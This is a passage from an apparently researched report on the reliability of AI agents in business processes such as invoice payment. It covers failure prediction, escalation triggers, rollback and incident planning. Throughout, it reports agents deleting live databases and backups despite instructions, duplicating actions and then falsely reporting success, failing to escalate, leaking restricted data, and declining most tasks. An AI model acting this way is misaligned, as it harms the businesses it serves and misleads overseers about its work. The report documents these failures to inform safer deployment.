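Celonis, which sells process mining software, makes a stronger claim. *Celonis says AI fails without context in operations* (MacAndrew, 2026) quotes Patrick Thompson, a senior executive at the company, as saying that 85–90% of AI fails because it has no context, a figure he attributed to MIT studies. The article gives MIT's figure as roughly 95% of pilot projects and doesn't say that MIT blamed a lack of context. Celonis had just launched a product called the Context Model, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation.

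SiliconANGLE's *Why AI agents fail* (2026) reports the same argument from a Celonis conference, with a more useful example. An agent sees that a customer's payment is overdue and escalates it. However, the customer pays only after full delivery, the goods are coming in two shipments, and the company sent the invoice too early. An agent that knew about the second shipment would leave finance alone and contact the logistics department. (The outlet's video arm was a paid media partner of the conference, although the article states that sponsors had no editorial control.)

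The example is plausible, but the article doesn't compare agents that have this information with agents that lack it. The claim is also about what an agent needs to know, so even if it is right, it doesn't follow that a log can identify the invoices the agent will get wrong.

### Agents with process knowledge

Khan and Farea (2026) did make such a comparison in *Grounding LLM Agents in Business Processes*. They gave one agent a map linking each business activity to the data it uses and the activity that follows. When a user asks for a purchase order and then a goods receipt, the map shows which records to create, in what sequence, and which types the purchase order can have (NB, UB or FO). A second agent received only the names of data collections and fields that seemed to match the request. Both agents ran on the same 30-billion-parameter model and worked on a mock system.

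Each agent tried 81 tasks three times. The agent with the map completed the task in 38.7% of its runs, and the agent without it in 10.3%. Much of the gap arose because the agent without the map often neither read nor wrote any business data. This happened in 173 of its 243 runs, compared with 78 for the agent with the map. In the remaining runs, the agent with the map completed about 57% of tasks and the other agent about 36%.

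On an earlier set of 26 tasks, the agent with the map did worse, completing 19.2% of them compared with 29.5% for the other agent. With so few tasks, that difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.46), and Khan and Farea base their conclusions on the larger set. But the difference may still be real, because they also found that when the agent's search began with the wrong kind of record, the map led it to the wrong sequence of steps. An invoice agent that mistakes a credit note for an invoice could go wrong in the same way, even with an accurate map.

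The larger result doesn't show how much the order of steps matters, because the map also contained required fields and valid codes. In a separate test of requests that need an exact code, the agent without the map made an invalid call in 100 of the 127 runs in which it tried to write data. Giving the agent the codes as plain text reduced this to 59 of 128 runs, and the full map reduced it to 3 of 101. The test favours the map, because the mock system checked the calls against the same data that Khan and Farea had used to build the map. They built the map from reference models and a hand-written list of links, so the test provides little evidence about knowledge mined from a company's log.

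The parcel study comes closer to that, because its rules came from recordings of two auditors at work. On 139 cases set aside for testing, the first version of the rules made strong models less accurate. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 82.7% correct without rules to 74.1% with them, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 84.2% to 77.0%, which is also what approving every appeal would have scored. A weaker model, Kimi K2.5, gained 22.8 points. Zha and colleagues suggest that strong models follow written rules even when they would decide better without them.

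The rules helped in other tests in the same study. On the 993 cases in the table, a refined version of them raised Opus's score from 43.8% to 69.8%. On 297 decisions from the 2012 loan log, an initial set of rules raised the average accuracy of three models from 64.3% to 83.9%. So knowledge drawn from past work can help an agent a great deal, but a company can't assume it will.

One of the rules shows how past records can mislead. The model was supposed to reject an appeal if the parcel had a code for shared liability. But the auditing software displays the current code, and a reviewer may have assigned that code only minutes earlier, while granting the appeal. Accuracy dropped from 90% to 70% in one small batch of cases before the researchers found the problem. The auditors knew that the software worked this way, but no document mentioned it.

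### What people find hard

Event logs contain signs of where clerks struggled, such as long delays, repeated steps and cases passed from desk to desk, but an agent may struggle with different parts of the process.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) compares human and agent difficulty on 108 long computer tasks, measuring human difficulty by the time a skilled person would need. It counts a task as hard for agents if five models earned less than 30% of the available credit on average. Of the tasks that would take a person more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for agents, compared with 57.4% of the medium tasks and 44.4% of those that would take less than half an hour. Closing a moving pop-up window, for example, is easy for a person, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the window used to be.

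Human difficulty is therefore a useful guide, but it misses a lot. The figure for easy tasks is weak evidence. If the comparison covers all 108 tasks, the published percentages imply that only nine were easy for people, and that four of those were hard for agents. The models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may fail on fewer of the tasks that people find easy. *OS-Omni* (November 2026) still warns that difficulty for people and difficulty for agents "can diverge sharply". It notes that people are slow at repetitive data entry, while agents have trouble confirming that a file was saved.

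Rarity in a company's log also differs from rarity in a language model's training data. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) collects evidence that models do worse on subjects that are rare in their training data, such as uncommon diseases and local statutes. A foreign tax invoice might arrive at a company only once a year, even though thousands of web pages in the training data describe such invoices. The company's private abbreviations might appear in half its cases but never in the training data. In the parcel study, reviewers marked a change of liability with the prefix "C:", an undocumented convention that a model could not have learned in training.

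Agents also do the work differently from people. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues recorded people and agents doing the same 16 tasks. The agents wrote programs for almost everything, including design work, which people did with menus and the mouse. If an agent matches 500 invoices with one script, a single error in the script can make all 500 matches wrong. Logs of clerks matching invoices one at a time would not contain a failure like this.

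People also change their habits. The same study found that workers who used AI to automate a task took 17.7% longer, largely because they had to check and debug the results, while those who used AI only to assist them were 24.3% faster. The tools are from 2025, so these numbers may have changed. If clerks at the invoice company begin to double-check the agent's matches, the process gains a step that wasn't in the old log. Suppliers may adapt too, for instance by splitting a large invoice if they notice that the agent approves small ones faster.

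### Past behaviour doesn't justify an action

Yang and colleagues argue in *From Event Logs to Governed Action* that even if a log reliably showed what usually happens, it would not establish what an agent should do. An agent that learns from the small invoice company's log could conclude from the forty rent payments that skipping approval is normal. The log doesn't record the standing agreement that covers those payments, and nothing in it authorises the agent to pay another invoice without approval.

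A log also records only the result of the action someone took, not what would have happened with the alternatives. Suppose clerks phone the supplier about some disputed invoices and write about the rest, and the disputes handled by phone end sooner. Phoning may work better, or clerks may phone only about the easy disputes. Having an agent phone every supplier would show which explanation is right, but suppliers would be affected if phoning turned out to work badly.

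Yang and colleagues therefore want every recommendation to include who has the authority to approve the action and what kind of evidence supports it, from a mere association in past data to a verified intervention. They also want a system to be able to act, wait for more evidence, ask for approval or refuse, and they want tests to reward it for refusing when the log contains too little evidence. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments, so it doesn't show that agents built this way would make fewer mistakes. Under its argument, companies could still use logs to predict failures, but they would have to check the predictions by running the agent.

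### An audit before launch

A company that already has a log and an agent can do this in four steps:

1. Group past cases by how common their variant is and by how much a mistake would cost. The $600,000 machine belongs in a different group from the other ⟨R, M, A, P⟩ invoices.
2. Take a sample from each group and have the agent process those cases in a test copy of the software, with only the information that the clerk had at the time.
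3. Compare the agent's result with the known outcome.
4. After launch, draw new samples and estimate the failure rates again.

The second step is the hardest. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a replay in which the agent receives recorded tool results instead of querying live systems. This is inexpensive and safe, but it works only for lookups that were made in the original case. If the agent looks up a contract that the clerk never opened, there is no recorded result. A simulated copy of the company's systems could supply one, but the company would have to trust the simulation. According to *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (2026), matching past outcomes exactly should be only the first test of a simulation, because it may still respond wrongly when something changes.

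One replay per case may not be enough. In *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), an agent processed the same record, which had a negative trade price, three times. It quarantined the record every time but alerted a person only once, a difference that comparing final decisions would have missed.

The known outcome can also be wrong. The company paid the consulting invoice without the required review, so an agent that made the same mistake would be marked correct. If staff see the agent's answer before they decide, as the parcel auditors did, they may go along with it and make the agent look more accurate than it is. At least some reviewers should work without seeing the agent's answer, both in the audit and after launch.

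The larger invoice company provides an example (the failure rates are invented). Suppose that 9,000 of its 10,000 invoices belong to common variants, on which the agent fails 1% of the time, and 1,000 belong to rare ones, on which it fails 15% of the time. That makes 90 failures on common invoices and 150 on rare ones, or 2.4% overall. The company can afford to check 200 invoices:

| Sample of 200 | Expected failures if the rates are 1% and 15% | Expected failures if every invoice fails at 2.4% |
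|---|---|---|
| Random | 5 | 5 |
| 150 rare, 50 common | 23 | 5 |

Concentrating on rare invoices finds almost five times as many failures for the same effort if the common view is right about this company, but no more if all invoices are equally risky.

It also has drawbacks. The 23 failures are 11.5% of the sample, which someone could easily mistake for the agent's failure rate. To get the overall rate, the company has to weight the two groups by their real shares: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 15% = 2.4%. The company also can't learn much about the other 8,950 common invoices by checking only 50. At a failure rate of 1%, there is a 61% chance that all 50 are fine, and the company might then stop checking a group that produces 90 failures a year. Checking about 140 common invoices and 60 rare ones would give a more accurate overall rate.

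The cost of mistakes can also change the allocation. If a mistake on one of 100 very expensive invoices would cost more than all the other mistakes combined, the company should probably check all 100, even if their variants are ordinary. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise recommends considering both how often each kind of failure occurs and how much it costs.

Each failure is worth investigating, because similar ones may follow. In a 500-task test of an agent system for education, *DeepEdu-F* (2026) counted 142 confirmed failures, 81% of which resembled at least one later failure, even though the system was supposed to learn from its mistakes. Software judged the resemblance from written descriptions of the errors, so the percentage is approximate. By the earlier coverage estimate, about 4% of the larger company's next invoices will follow a sequence that isn't in the log.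 Replaying the log can't cover those invoices, which is one reason to keep sampling after launch.

### An experiment that would settle it

The same method on a larger scale could test the common view itself. Before launching the agent, a company would save a fixed copy of its log and record how common each variant is, which cases deviate, and which groups of cases it expects the agent to get wrong. The agent would then process new invoices alongside the clerks, without its decisions taking effect. Reviewers would decide the correct result for each invoice without knowing the agent's answers or the groups. The agent should process each invoice several times, to distinguish invoices it finds hard from random errors.

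The number of invoices needed depends on which claim the company wants to test. If the agent fails on 1% of common invoices and 15% of rare ones, checking about 60 of each would usually be enough to show that it fails more often on rare ones. Only a tenth of the company's invoices are rare, so to show that they account for *most* failures, it would have to show that their failure rate is more than nine times that of common ones. That would take a random sample of roughly 5,000 invoices. Few companies would check that many by hand for research, which may be why no such study exists.

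The analysis would have to compare rare and common cases of similar length. It should also test whether a model that reads only the invoice and the contract predicts the failures as well as one that also knows the variant from the log. If it does, the company doesn't need process mining for this purpose.

Exceptions that have never happened need a separate test. *AppSci-Bench* includes one such test, an invoice task that removes every example of several kinds of fault from the past data the agent's builder can see, then scores the agent on 60 invoices. A company could do the same with its own log, for instance by hiding all the duplicate bills and checking whether the agent still catches them.

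One company's result wouldn't show whether logs can predict an agent's failures at other companies. A process like the road fines has almost no rare cases, while most sepsis patients follow a unique sequence, so the experiment would have to cover both kinds of process. It would also have to be repeated some months after launch, once the clerks and suppliers are used to the agent.

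## How do escalation and rollback work, and when do they fail?

An audit can show which invoices a company's agent tends to get wrong, but the agent will still make mistakes after launch. The company therefore needs a way to pass risky cases to a person before the agent acts (escalation) and a way to undo mistakes afterwards (rollback). *SHIELDA* (2025), a framework for handling exceptions in agents' work, combines both in a library of prepared responses. Each response consists of local handling, flow control and state recovery. For an invoice agent that can't reach the purchasing system, these could mean retrying the lookup, putting the invoice on hold, and cancelling a payment it had already scheduled. Escalation can be part of a prepared response, or the last resort when all other recovery attempts have failed.

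### What triggers a handover

Four kinds of trigger are common, and each misses different mistakes:

| Trigger | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | a person checks every change to a supplier's bank details | problems that nobody wrote a rule for |
| Spending limit | a person checks every payment above $10,000 | small mistakes that add up |
| Low confidence | a person checks every invoice on which the agent is less than 90% sure | mistakes the agent is sure about |
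| Unfamiliar case | a person checks every invoice whose sequence of steps isn't in the log | mistakes in ordinary sequences |

(The step limits on many deployed agents are fixed rules too.)

The consulting invoice from the first section would have passed most of these checks, since its sequence was common, the written rule was out of date and the agent had no obvious reason for doubt. A $10,000 spending limit would have sent the $45,000 invoice to a person, but that reviewer might still have missed the problem if they saw only the agent's assurance that all was well. They would also have needed to see the vendor record, which had a field about procurement review.

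### What a trigger catches and what it costs

The larger invoice company's agent fails on 240 of 10,000 invoices. Suppose that a trigger flags 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

- 80% of 240 is 192 real failures.
- 5% of 9,760 is 488 false alarms.

The company's clerks receive 680 invoices, and 28% of them have a real problem. The trigger misses 48 failures, so the failure rate among the 9,320 invoices that the agent finishes alone is about 0.5%, down from 2.4%.

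Making the trigger more sensitive catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. Here are three settings (invented, like the failure rates), along with a simple rule that sends every rare variant to a person:

| Trigger | Invoices sent to people | Real failures among them | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 50% of failures and 1% of the rest | 218 | 120 | 120 |
| Flags 80% of failures and 5% of the rest | 680 | 192 | 48 |
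| Flags 95% of failures and 20% of the rest | 2,180 | 228 | 12 |
| Flags every rare variant | 1,000 | 150 | 90 |

Moving from the first setting to the second adds 462 reviews and catches 72 more failures, about six reviews per failure. Moving from the second to the third adds 1,500 reviews and catches 36 more failures, about 42 per failure. The third, most sensitive setting is worth using only if each of those 36 failures would cost more than about 42 reviews.

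The last row uses the previous section's assumption that the agent fails on 15% of rare invoices and 1% of common ones. The rule based on rarity creates more work than the second setting and misses almost twice as many failures, even though rare invoices account for most of the failures under this assumption, as the common view holds.

The table also assumes that clerks notice every problem in the invoices they receive. If they catch 35 in every 42, as in an earlier example, they correct 160 of the 192 failures in the second row, and 80 mistakes remain in total.

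### Do agents know when they are wrong?

A confidence trigger works only if an agent is less sure about the invoices it gets wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They gave each model research and airline customer service tasks and asked it to rate its confidence after finishing.

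An agent is well *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on 80% of the tasks to which it assigns 80% confidence. *Discrimination* is the probability that the agent assigns higher confidence to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Random confidence scores would give 50%.

A trigger needs confidence ratings that separate failures from successes (discrimination) more than it needs ratings that match the agent's actual accuracy (calibration). An agent that reported 97.6% confidence on every invoice would be perfectly calibrated at the larger company, where it gets 97.6% of them right, but its ratings couldn't help anyone choose which invoices to check. An agent that reported 60% for every correct invoice and 50% for every wrong one would be badly calibrated, yet a threshold of 55% would separate them perfectly. The trigger that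 flags 80% of failures and 5% of the rest has a discrimination of about 88%, which is the chance that it ranks a random failure as riskier than a random success, counting ties as half.

Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on the research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. So a company can't assume a better model will be better at choosing which cases to hand over. It would have to measure this on its own invoices, and ask for the agent's confidence before the payment rather than after.

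It would also need correct answers to measure against. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Agents looked less well calibrated on the full set because the faulty answer key sometimes marked a confident, correct answer as wrong. Clerks' mistaken decisions would have the same effect if a company used them as its answer key.

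### Cases that should have reached a person

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) reports that the customer support agents it tested sometimes closed tickets they should have escalated, but doesn't report how often. The tests covered only five support tasks, on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are both old by now.

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, report results from simulated companies in which several agents share the work. In one simulation, five service agents could each pay a customer compensation up to their own limit, and had to ask finance about anything larger. Together they exceeded the company's cap for that customer in 47 of 60 runs (78%), although each payment could be within the limit of the agent that made it. A limit on single payments can't prevent this, so the limit has to apply to the customer's total.

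An agent may not ask for help even when it can. In another simulation, a specialist agent could ask what the person requesting information was allowed to see, but it didn't do so in any of the 90 runs. Restricted information, such as performance ratings, reached an unauthorised person in 70 of them.

A handover can also go to the wrong reviewer. Ma and colleagues simulated a contract review in which agents chose a reviewer partly by how capable and confident each one claimed to be. Only one reviewer had access to the policy needed to judge the contract, and the workflow bypassed that reviewer in 149 of 240 runs (62.1%). The share ranged from 17% with GPT-5.6 Terra to 92% with Mistral Large 3. Removing time pressure helped more than any other change they tried.

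But the whole chain of errors continued to approval in only six of the 240 runs, because later steps can still stop a badly routed contract. After an automated repair of the workflow, none of 20 new runs bypassed the right reviewer, and all 20 escalated the contract. Every contract in that retest was flawed, though, so the results don't show whether the repaired workflow would also escalate sound contracts.

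Escalation to the right reviewer can still fail if the reviewer defers to someone senior. In a fourth simulation, someone blamed a supplier for an incident with an internal cause. AI reviewers repeated the false claim in 1.7% of runs when it came from an intern and in 20% when it came from a vice president with power over them. Ma and colleagues did not test human reviewers, who may be just as susceptible.

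### Cases handed over for no good reason

An agent that hands over too many cases is safe but not very useful. *ESCROW* (Shu, Dan and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a Canadian bank's system for checking the financial documents in mortgage applications. One of the paper's three categories covers cases that the agent escalated, refused or abandoned although the policy offered a solution. It also includes cases that the policy doesn't cover, where escalation may well be right, so the results don't show how many handovers were unnecessary.

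With only the bank's policies as instructions, the agent passed none of the 70 test cases in this category. It passed 43% after experts edited its instructions, and 63% after ESCROW, the paper's method for revising instructions from feedback, rewrote them. A case counted as passed if any of three attempts succeeded, so an agent with a single attempt would probably do worse.

ESCROW tells the agent to try every option that the policy allows and escalate only what remains. This could produce an agent that rarely asks for help. To prevent that, ESCROW rejects a revision if the pass rate in any category falls by more than 5%. In one experiment, it rejected four of nine revisions for this reason, even though each had looked better overall than a version it was keeping. A company that adjusts its triggers could run the same check for each type of invoice.

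Some tests count needless handovers as successes. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) tested *SagaLLM* (2025), which has a language model plan a task in advance along with the steps to undo it. The test, set in simulated telecom support, counts a run as successful if the agent either finishes the task or declines it without leaving unwanted changes behind. SagaLLM mostly declined, so it succeeded in 100% of runs but completed only 2% of the tasks. An agent with RAC, the researchers' own recovery software, succeeded in 99% of runs and completed 99% of the tasks.

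Asking for approval before every risky action has a similar drawback. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) applied such a rule to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rule asks for approval mainly before actions the agent couldn't simply undo. Of 770 successful runs without an attack, only 119 (15%) would have finished without a request for approval, compared with 118 under a cruder rule that asks before any change. Over all 1,209 runs without an attack, the reversibility rule would have asked slightly more often than the cruder one (1,904 times, compared with 1,895).

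### Transactions and sagas

An agent's mistake is easiest to undo when it is a change inside a single database. A *transaction* groups several changes so that either all take effect or none does. If a company records an invoice as paid and the matching budget entry in the same transaction then fails, the database cancels the first change too.

However, rolling back a transaction can't get money back from a bank, and transactions work badly for processes that take days. An open transaction can block other work on the same records. Perera and colleagues note that long transactions, or many at once, can cause chains of rollbacks or severe slowdowns.

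A *saga*, an idea that *POLAR* (2026) credits to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem, splits a long transaction into short ones, each with its own compensation. Buying a machine might look like this:

| Step | Compensation |
|---|---|
| T₁: reserve the budget | C₁: release the budget |
| T₂: send the order | C₂: cancel the order |
| T₃: pay a deposit | C₃: reclaim the deposit |
| T₄: book the installation | C₄: cancel the booking |

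If the booking fails, the company runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order, so the full sequence is T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁. Releasing the budget first would be risky, because another department could spend the money while the order was still active.

A saga doesn't restore the original situation exactly. The supplier may charge a cancellation fee, and the bank statement will show two payments instead of none. Other people can also act on the intermediate steps. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that compensation gets harder when several agents act at once. For instance, one agent might record a $2,000 credit from a supplier, and another might deduct that credit from the next payment. If the first agent then cancels the credit, the company has underpaid the supplier by $2,000 until someone corrects the payment.

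### How an invoice gets paid twice

Suppose an agent tells the bank to pay an invoice and the connection times out. The payment may or may not have gone through. If the agent tries again, it may pay twice, and if it gives up, the supplier may get nothing.

An *idempotency key* solves this when the bank supports it. The key is a label that the agent sends with the payment and repeats with every retry. The bank carries out at most one payment per key, so the agent can safely try again.

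*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time window. If a retry falls into the next time window, or if the agent words the payment reference differently, the key changes and the bank could pay again. A key based only on the supplier and the amount would block next month's rent as a duplicate. The company's own invoice number would be a better basis, although it wouldn't catch a supplier who sends the same bill under two numbers.

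Without a key, an agent can check whether the first attempt succeeded before trying again. This helps, but a slow first attempt can still go through after the check. *Verified Tool Calls* acknowledges this gap, and *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) contains an example. In a test with deliberate faults, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish an announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It checked the account's recent posts and then published again. The first post went through at 90 seconds, so the announcement appeared twice, and the agent reported the job complete. In another run, the same model attached a key to its first attempt, which made repeating it safe. GPT-5.4 mini sent an email twice after a server error and also reported success. These are individual runs and don't show how often agents repeat an action.

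Agents need to be able to retry, since many faults are temporary. In Gupta's tests, a simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 deliberate faults (81%). An agent that also reflected on its failures recovered from 35 of 52 (67%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

If the invoice is paid twice and the rule against double payments flags it, the company can ask for a refund or deduct the amount from the supplier's next invoice. The correction needs its own key, because without one, an agent that repeats the deduction after a timeout would underpay the supplier. The correction also needs a record of both payments, because a program that compensates only completed steps will skip the payment that timed out if the agent's log lists it as failed.

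### What can be undone

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's state from the state of the world. A program can always return an agent to an earlier point by deleting the later part of its text, but any payment the agent made in the meantime remains. The paper calls an action *reversible* if a second action can restore the world exactly, *compensable* if its effects can only be compensated for, at an acceptable cost, and *irreversible* if no compensation exists or compensation costs too much.

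Waghmare and Sufi use five classes. They sorted 536 tools that agents can use through MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to software. (The invoice examples are added here.)

| Class | How to undo it | Invoice example | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | nothing to undo | look up an order | 333 |
| Restorable | put back the recorded earlier state | correct a draft invoice | 31 |
| Compensable | take a further step at a known, limited cost | cancel an order for a fixed fee | 18 |
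| Hard to recover | get help from a person or an outside process | reclaim a payment from a supplier | 39 |
| Irreversible | impossible | email one supplier another supplier's prices | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 (57%) are in the irreversible class and only 49 (24%) are restorable or compensable. These numbers are uncertain because the labels are drafts. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested, the new ratings matched the old ones for only 75 and were stricter for 67. The table may therefore overstate how easily changes can be undone.

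An action counts as restorable only if someone recorded the full earlier state, the agent already has permission to restore it, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. An ordinary edit to an invoice record can fail the first condition if the log contains only the fact of the edit and not the old value.

Hidden automatic changes, like those in *World of Workflows*, also complicate rollback, because restoring the field the agent changed may leave the other changes in place.

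Restoring an earlier state can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on files that an agent and then a colleague had edited. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's edit in all eight cases. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs (four cases), and left the file for a person to sort out when the edits were on the same line (the other four). In a database test, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database exactly to its state before the agent started, but also deleted the other person's row.

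If an agent enters the wrong bank account number in a supplier's record and a clerk later updates the address, rolling back the whole record would also bring back the old address. It would be safer to restore only the account number, and only if nobody has changed it since the agent's error.

### Tests of undo mechanisms

Undo mechanisms for agents are still uncommon, at least in research. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory over time, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Several of those only correct the agent's memory or an unfinished workflow, and the survey describes undoing outside effects, such as payments, as "rarer still". *POLAR* describes STRATUS, a system in which a separate undo agent keeps a stack of executed actions and can reverse them.

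The most detailed results come from Perera and colleagues. RAC records every tool call. When a call fails, it retries if the error looks temporary, then looks for an alternative tool, and finally undoes the earlier actions in reverse order. For this it uses pairs of tools, such as one that books a flight and another that cancels it, and passes the booking reference from the first to the second. (The retry is safe for a payment only if the call has an idempotency key.)

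The researchers added three tests with failures that the task description doesn't mention. In two of them, machines break down while the agent is scheduling jobs, either temporarily or for good. In the third, the agent books flights for three people, but the third booking always fails, so the agent has to cancel the first two. They ran each test three times per system:

| Test | Plain agent | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
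|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary breakdowns | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Permanent breakdowns | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Third booking fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Third booking fails, with GPT-5.4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The first three rows used Gemini 2.5 Flash. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, none of the four systems cancelled the bookings properly in any run. The paper suggests hallucinations as the reason. Three runs per system is a very small sample, but failing all 12 is a bad sign because cancelling two bookings is about the simplest possible saga.

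A system can also undo too much. In one extra test without limits on time or cost, SagaLLM kept replanning and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up.

The comparison may favour RAC because Perera and colleagues developed it themselves. They also had to repair SagaLLM's code before testing it, so the original version might have done better.

RAC also treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensation for that tool. This is risky because a tool may lack a compensation precisely because its action is irreversible, so RAC would treat an email that reveals confidential prices like a harmless lookup. Waghmare and Sufi instead treat an unknown action as irreversible until someone classifies it. This leads to more requests for approval, but it is probably the better default for a company that pays invoices.

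### A deleted database

Antipov (July 2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a database after mistaking the live system for a test copy. Backups restored only part of the data. Antipov draws a lesson about the risk of giving an agent unlimited permissions.

The same command would have done little harm in a test copy, which a developer can usually rebuild. In the live system, the damage depended on what the backups contained. A label that called the command reversible or irreversible regardless of where it ran would have been wrong in one of the two places.

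The agent must also be unable to delete the backups. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reported in April 2026 that a coding agent from Cursor had wiped a company's database in nine seconds. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) names the company as PocketOS and says the agent deleted the backups as well, but it is a community blog post, so its details are less certain. The risk still exists wherever the same password or key gives access to both the data and its backups. Nine seconds is too short for a person to step in, so an approval request would have had to come before the command.

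Telling an agent not to delete anything is weaker protection than withholding permission to delete. Rabanser and colleagues mention a case in which an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

Restoring a working backup can reintroduce double payments. The larger invoice company handles about 40 invoices per working day. Suppose an agent deletes the invoice database one evening and the company restores the previous night's backup. The bank has already sent that day's payments, but the restored records show those invoices as unpaid, so an agent working through the list the next morning would pay them again. Keys based on invoice numbers would prevent this if the bank still has them on record. Otherwise, someone has to compare the restored records with the bank statement before the agent starts work.

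## Do plans made before deployment anticipate the failures seen in production?

A company that restores its invoice database will avoid double payments only if someone anticipated them. No published study appears to have measured how often plans for business agents anticipate the failures that follow. The closest evidence comes from one personal assistant, hospitals and ordinary software. In the hospitals, staff had listed about 60 to 70% of the incidents that people reported. The software failures suggest that a response prepared for a foreseen problem can still go wrong.

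### Measuring anticipation

A plan fully anticipates a failure if it lists the cause, its trigger fires and its response works. Suppose a company records 40 incidents in its agent's first year (the figures are invented):

| | Incidents | Share of all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| The plan listed the cause | 24 | 60% |
| The trigger also fired | 12 | 30% |
| The recovery also succeeded | 8 | 20% |

The company could truthfully report any of these percentages, but only the last one counts incidents that the plan dealt with. The plan might list double payments, for example, but check only for repeated invoice numbers, so it would miss a supplier who billed twice under different numbers. Or the check might work, but the supplier might refuse to refund the money.

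Improving the triggers would have helped the company more than listing more causes. If every trigger for a listed cause had fired, and recovery had still worked two thirds of the time, the plan would have dealt with 16 incidents instead of 8. Listing all 40 causes, with triggers and recovery no better than before, would have raised the total only to about 13.

A vague plan can inflate the first percentage. The entry "The agent makes a mistake" covers all 40 incidents, but nobody can build a trigger from it. An entry should count only if it is specific enough to have its own trigger and response.

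### Silent failures in a personal assistant

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, examines a single agent system in detail. It is a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs on a Mac, such as writing an evening digest, and sends the results over WhatsApp and Discord. It had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks. Over eight weeks in spring 2026, Wu documented 22 silent failures, in which something went wrong while the automatic checks reported that all was well:

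| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the computer or platform | 1 | A text tool stopped at invalid characters, which disabled a monitoring script for seven days |
| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| Lost or diluted errors | 5 | A provider's free quota ran out, but the alert said only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
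| False content made from errors | 4 | A language model received error messages instead of notes and wrote about a "platform crisis" that never happened |
| Omitted steps and faulty diagnosis | 8 | A new job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

A person first noticed about 70% of the failures by looking at the assistant's output, for instance when a daily analysis didn't arrive. By then, those failures had lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. In the longest, the Mac's security settings blocked backups to an external disk. The settings also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, which returned empty results that looked normal. A rollback plan that relied on those backups would have failed.

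In another incident, the assistant's gateway was down for nine hours despite three safeguards for such an outage. A quiet-hours filter silenced the alerts, including those on the emergency channel. A second program logged a warning but alerted nobody, and a restart script reported success without checking that the gateway worked. The plan had anticipated the cause, but the triggers and the response all failed.

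Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the checks in place at the time could have caught them. The checks could not have fully prevented any of the 15, and would have given a partial warning in two. In 12 cases (80%), the checks had never covered that kind of problem. Wu judged that checks added afterwards would stop 13 of the 15 (87%) from recurring, counting partial protection. This is mostly a prediction, although Wu tests new checks by deliberately recreating the fault.

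The 0% prevention rate is much less informative than it looks. The study included an incident only if it reached production while all automatic indicators stayed green, so it excluded any problem that an existing check had caught in time. The true prevention rate for this assistant is unknown. If 100 faults had occurred and the checks had stopped 85 of them, an audit of the other 15 would still find a rate of 0%, although the true rate was 85%.

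The assistant in the study serves one person and deals with no suppliers, clerks or approval rules, so the mix of failures could be quite different in invoicing. Wu designed the system, runs it, and classified the incidents with the help of Claude, which also drafted the paper. No independent person checked the classification. Wu spends half an hour a week looking for problems in the output, so a less attentive owner might notice fewer.

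Companies that plan from published research may overlook failures it doesn't cover. Al Hasan and Biswas found no papers in their collection on destructive operations, or on coding agents getting around permissions, which happened in 100 of their incidents. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) compared their 487 records with a suite of 1,054 security tests. An attacker triggers the failure in every test, but 92 of the records describe failures without an attacker.

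### Hospital plans and hospital incidents

Hospitals have a longer record of comparing plans with incidents. In a *failure mode and effects analysis*, a team maps a process, lists the ways each step could go wrong, and scores each possible failure for severity, frequency and how hard it is to detect.

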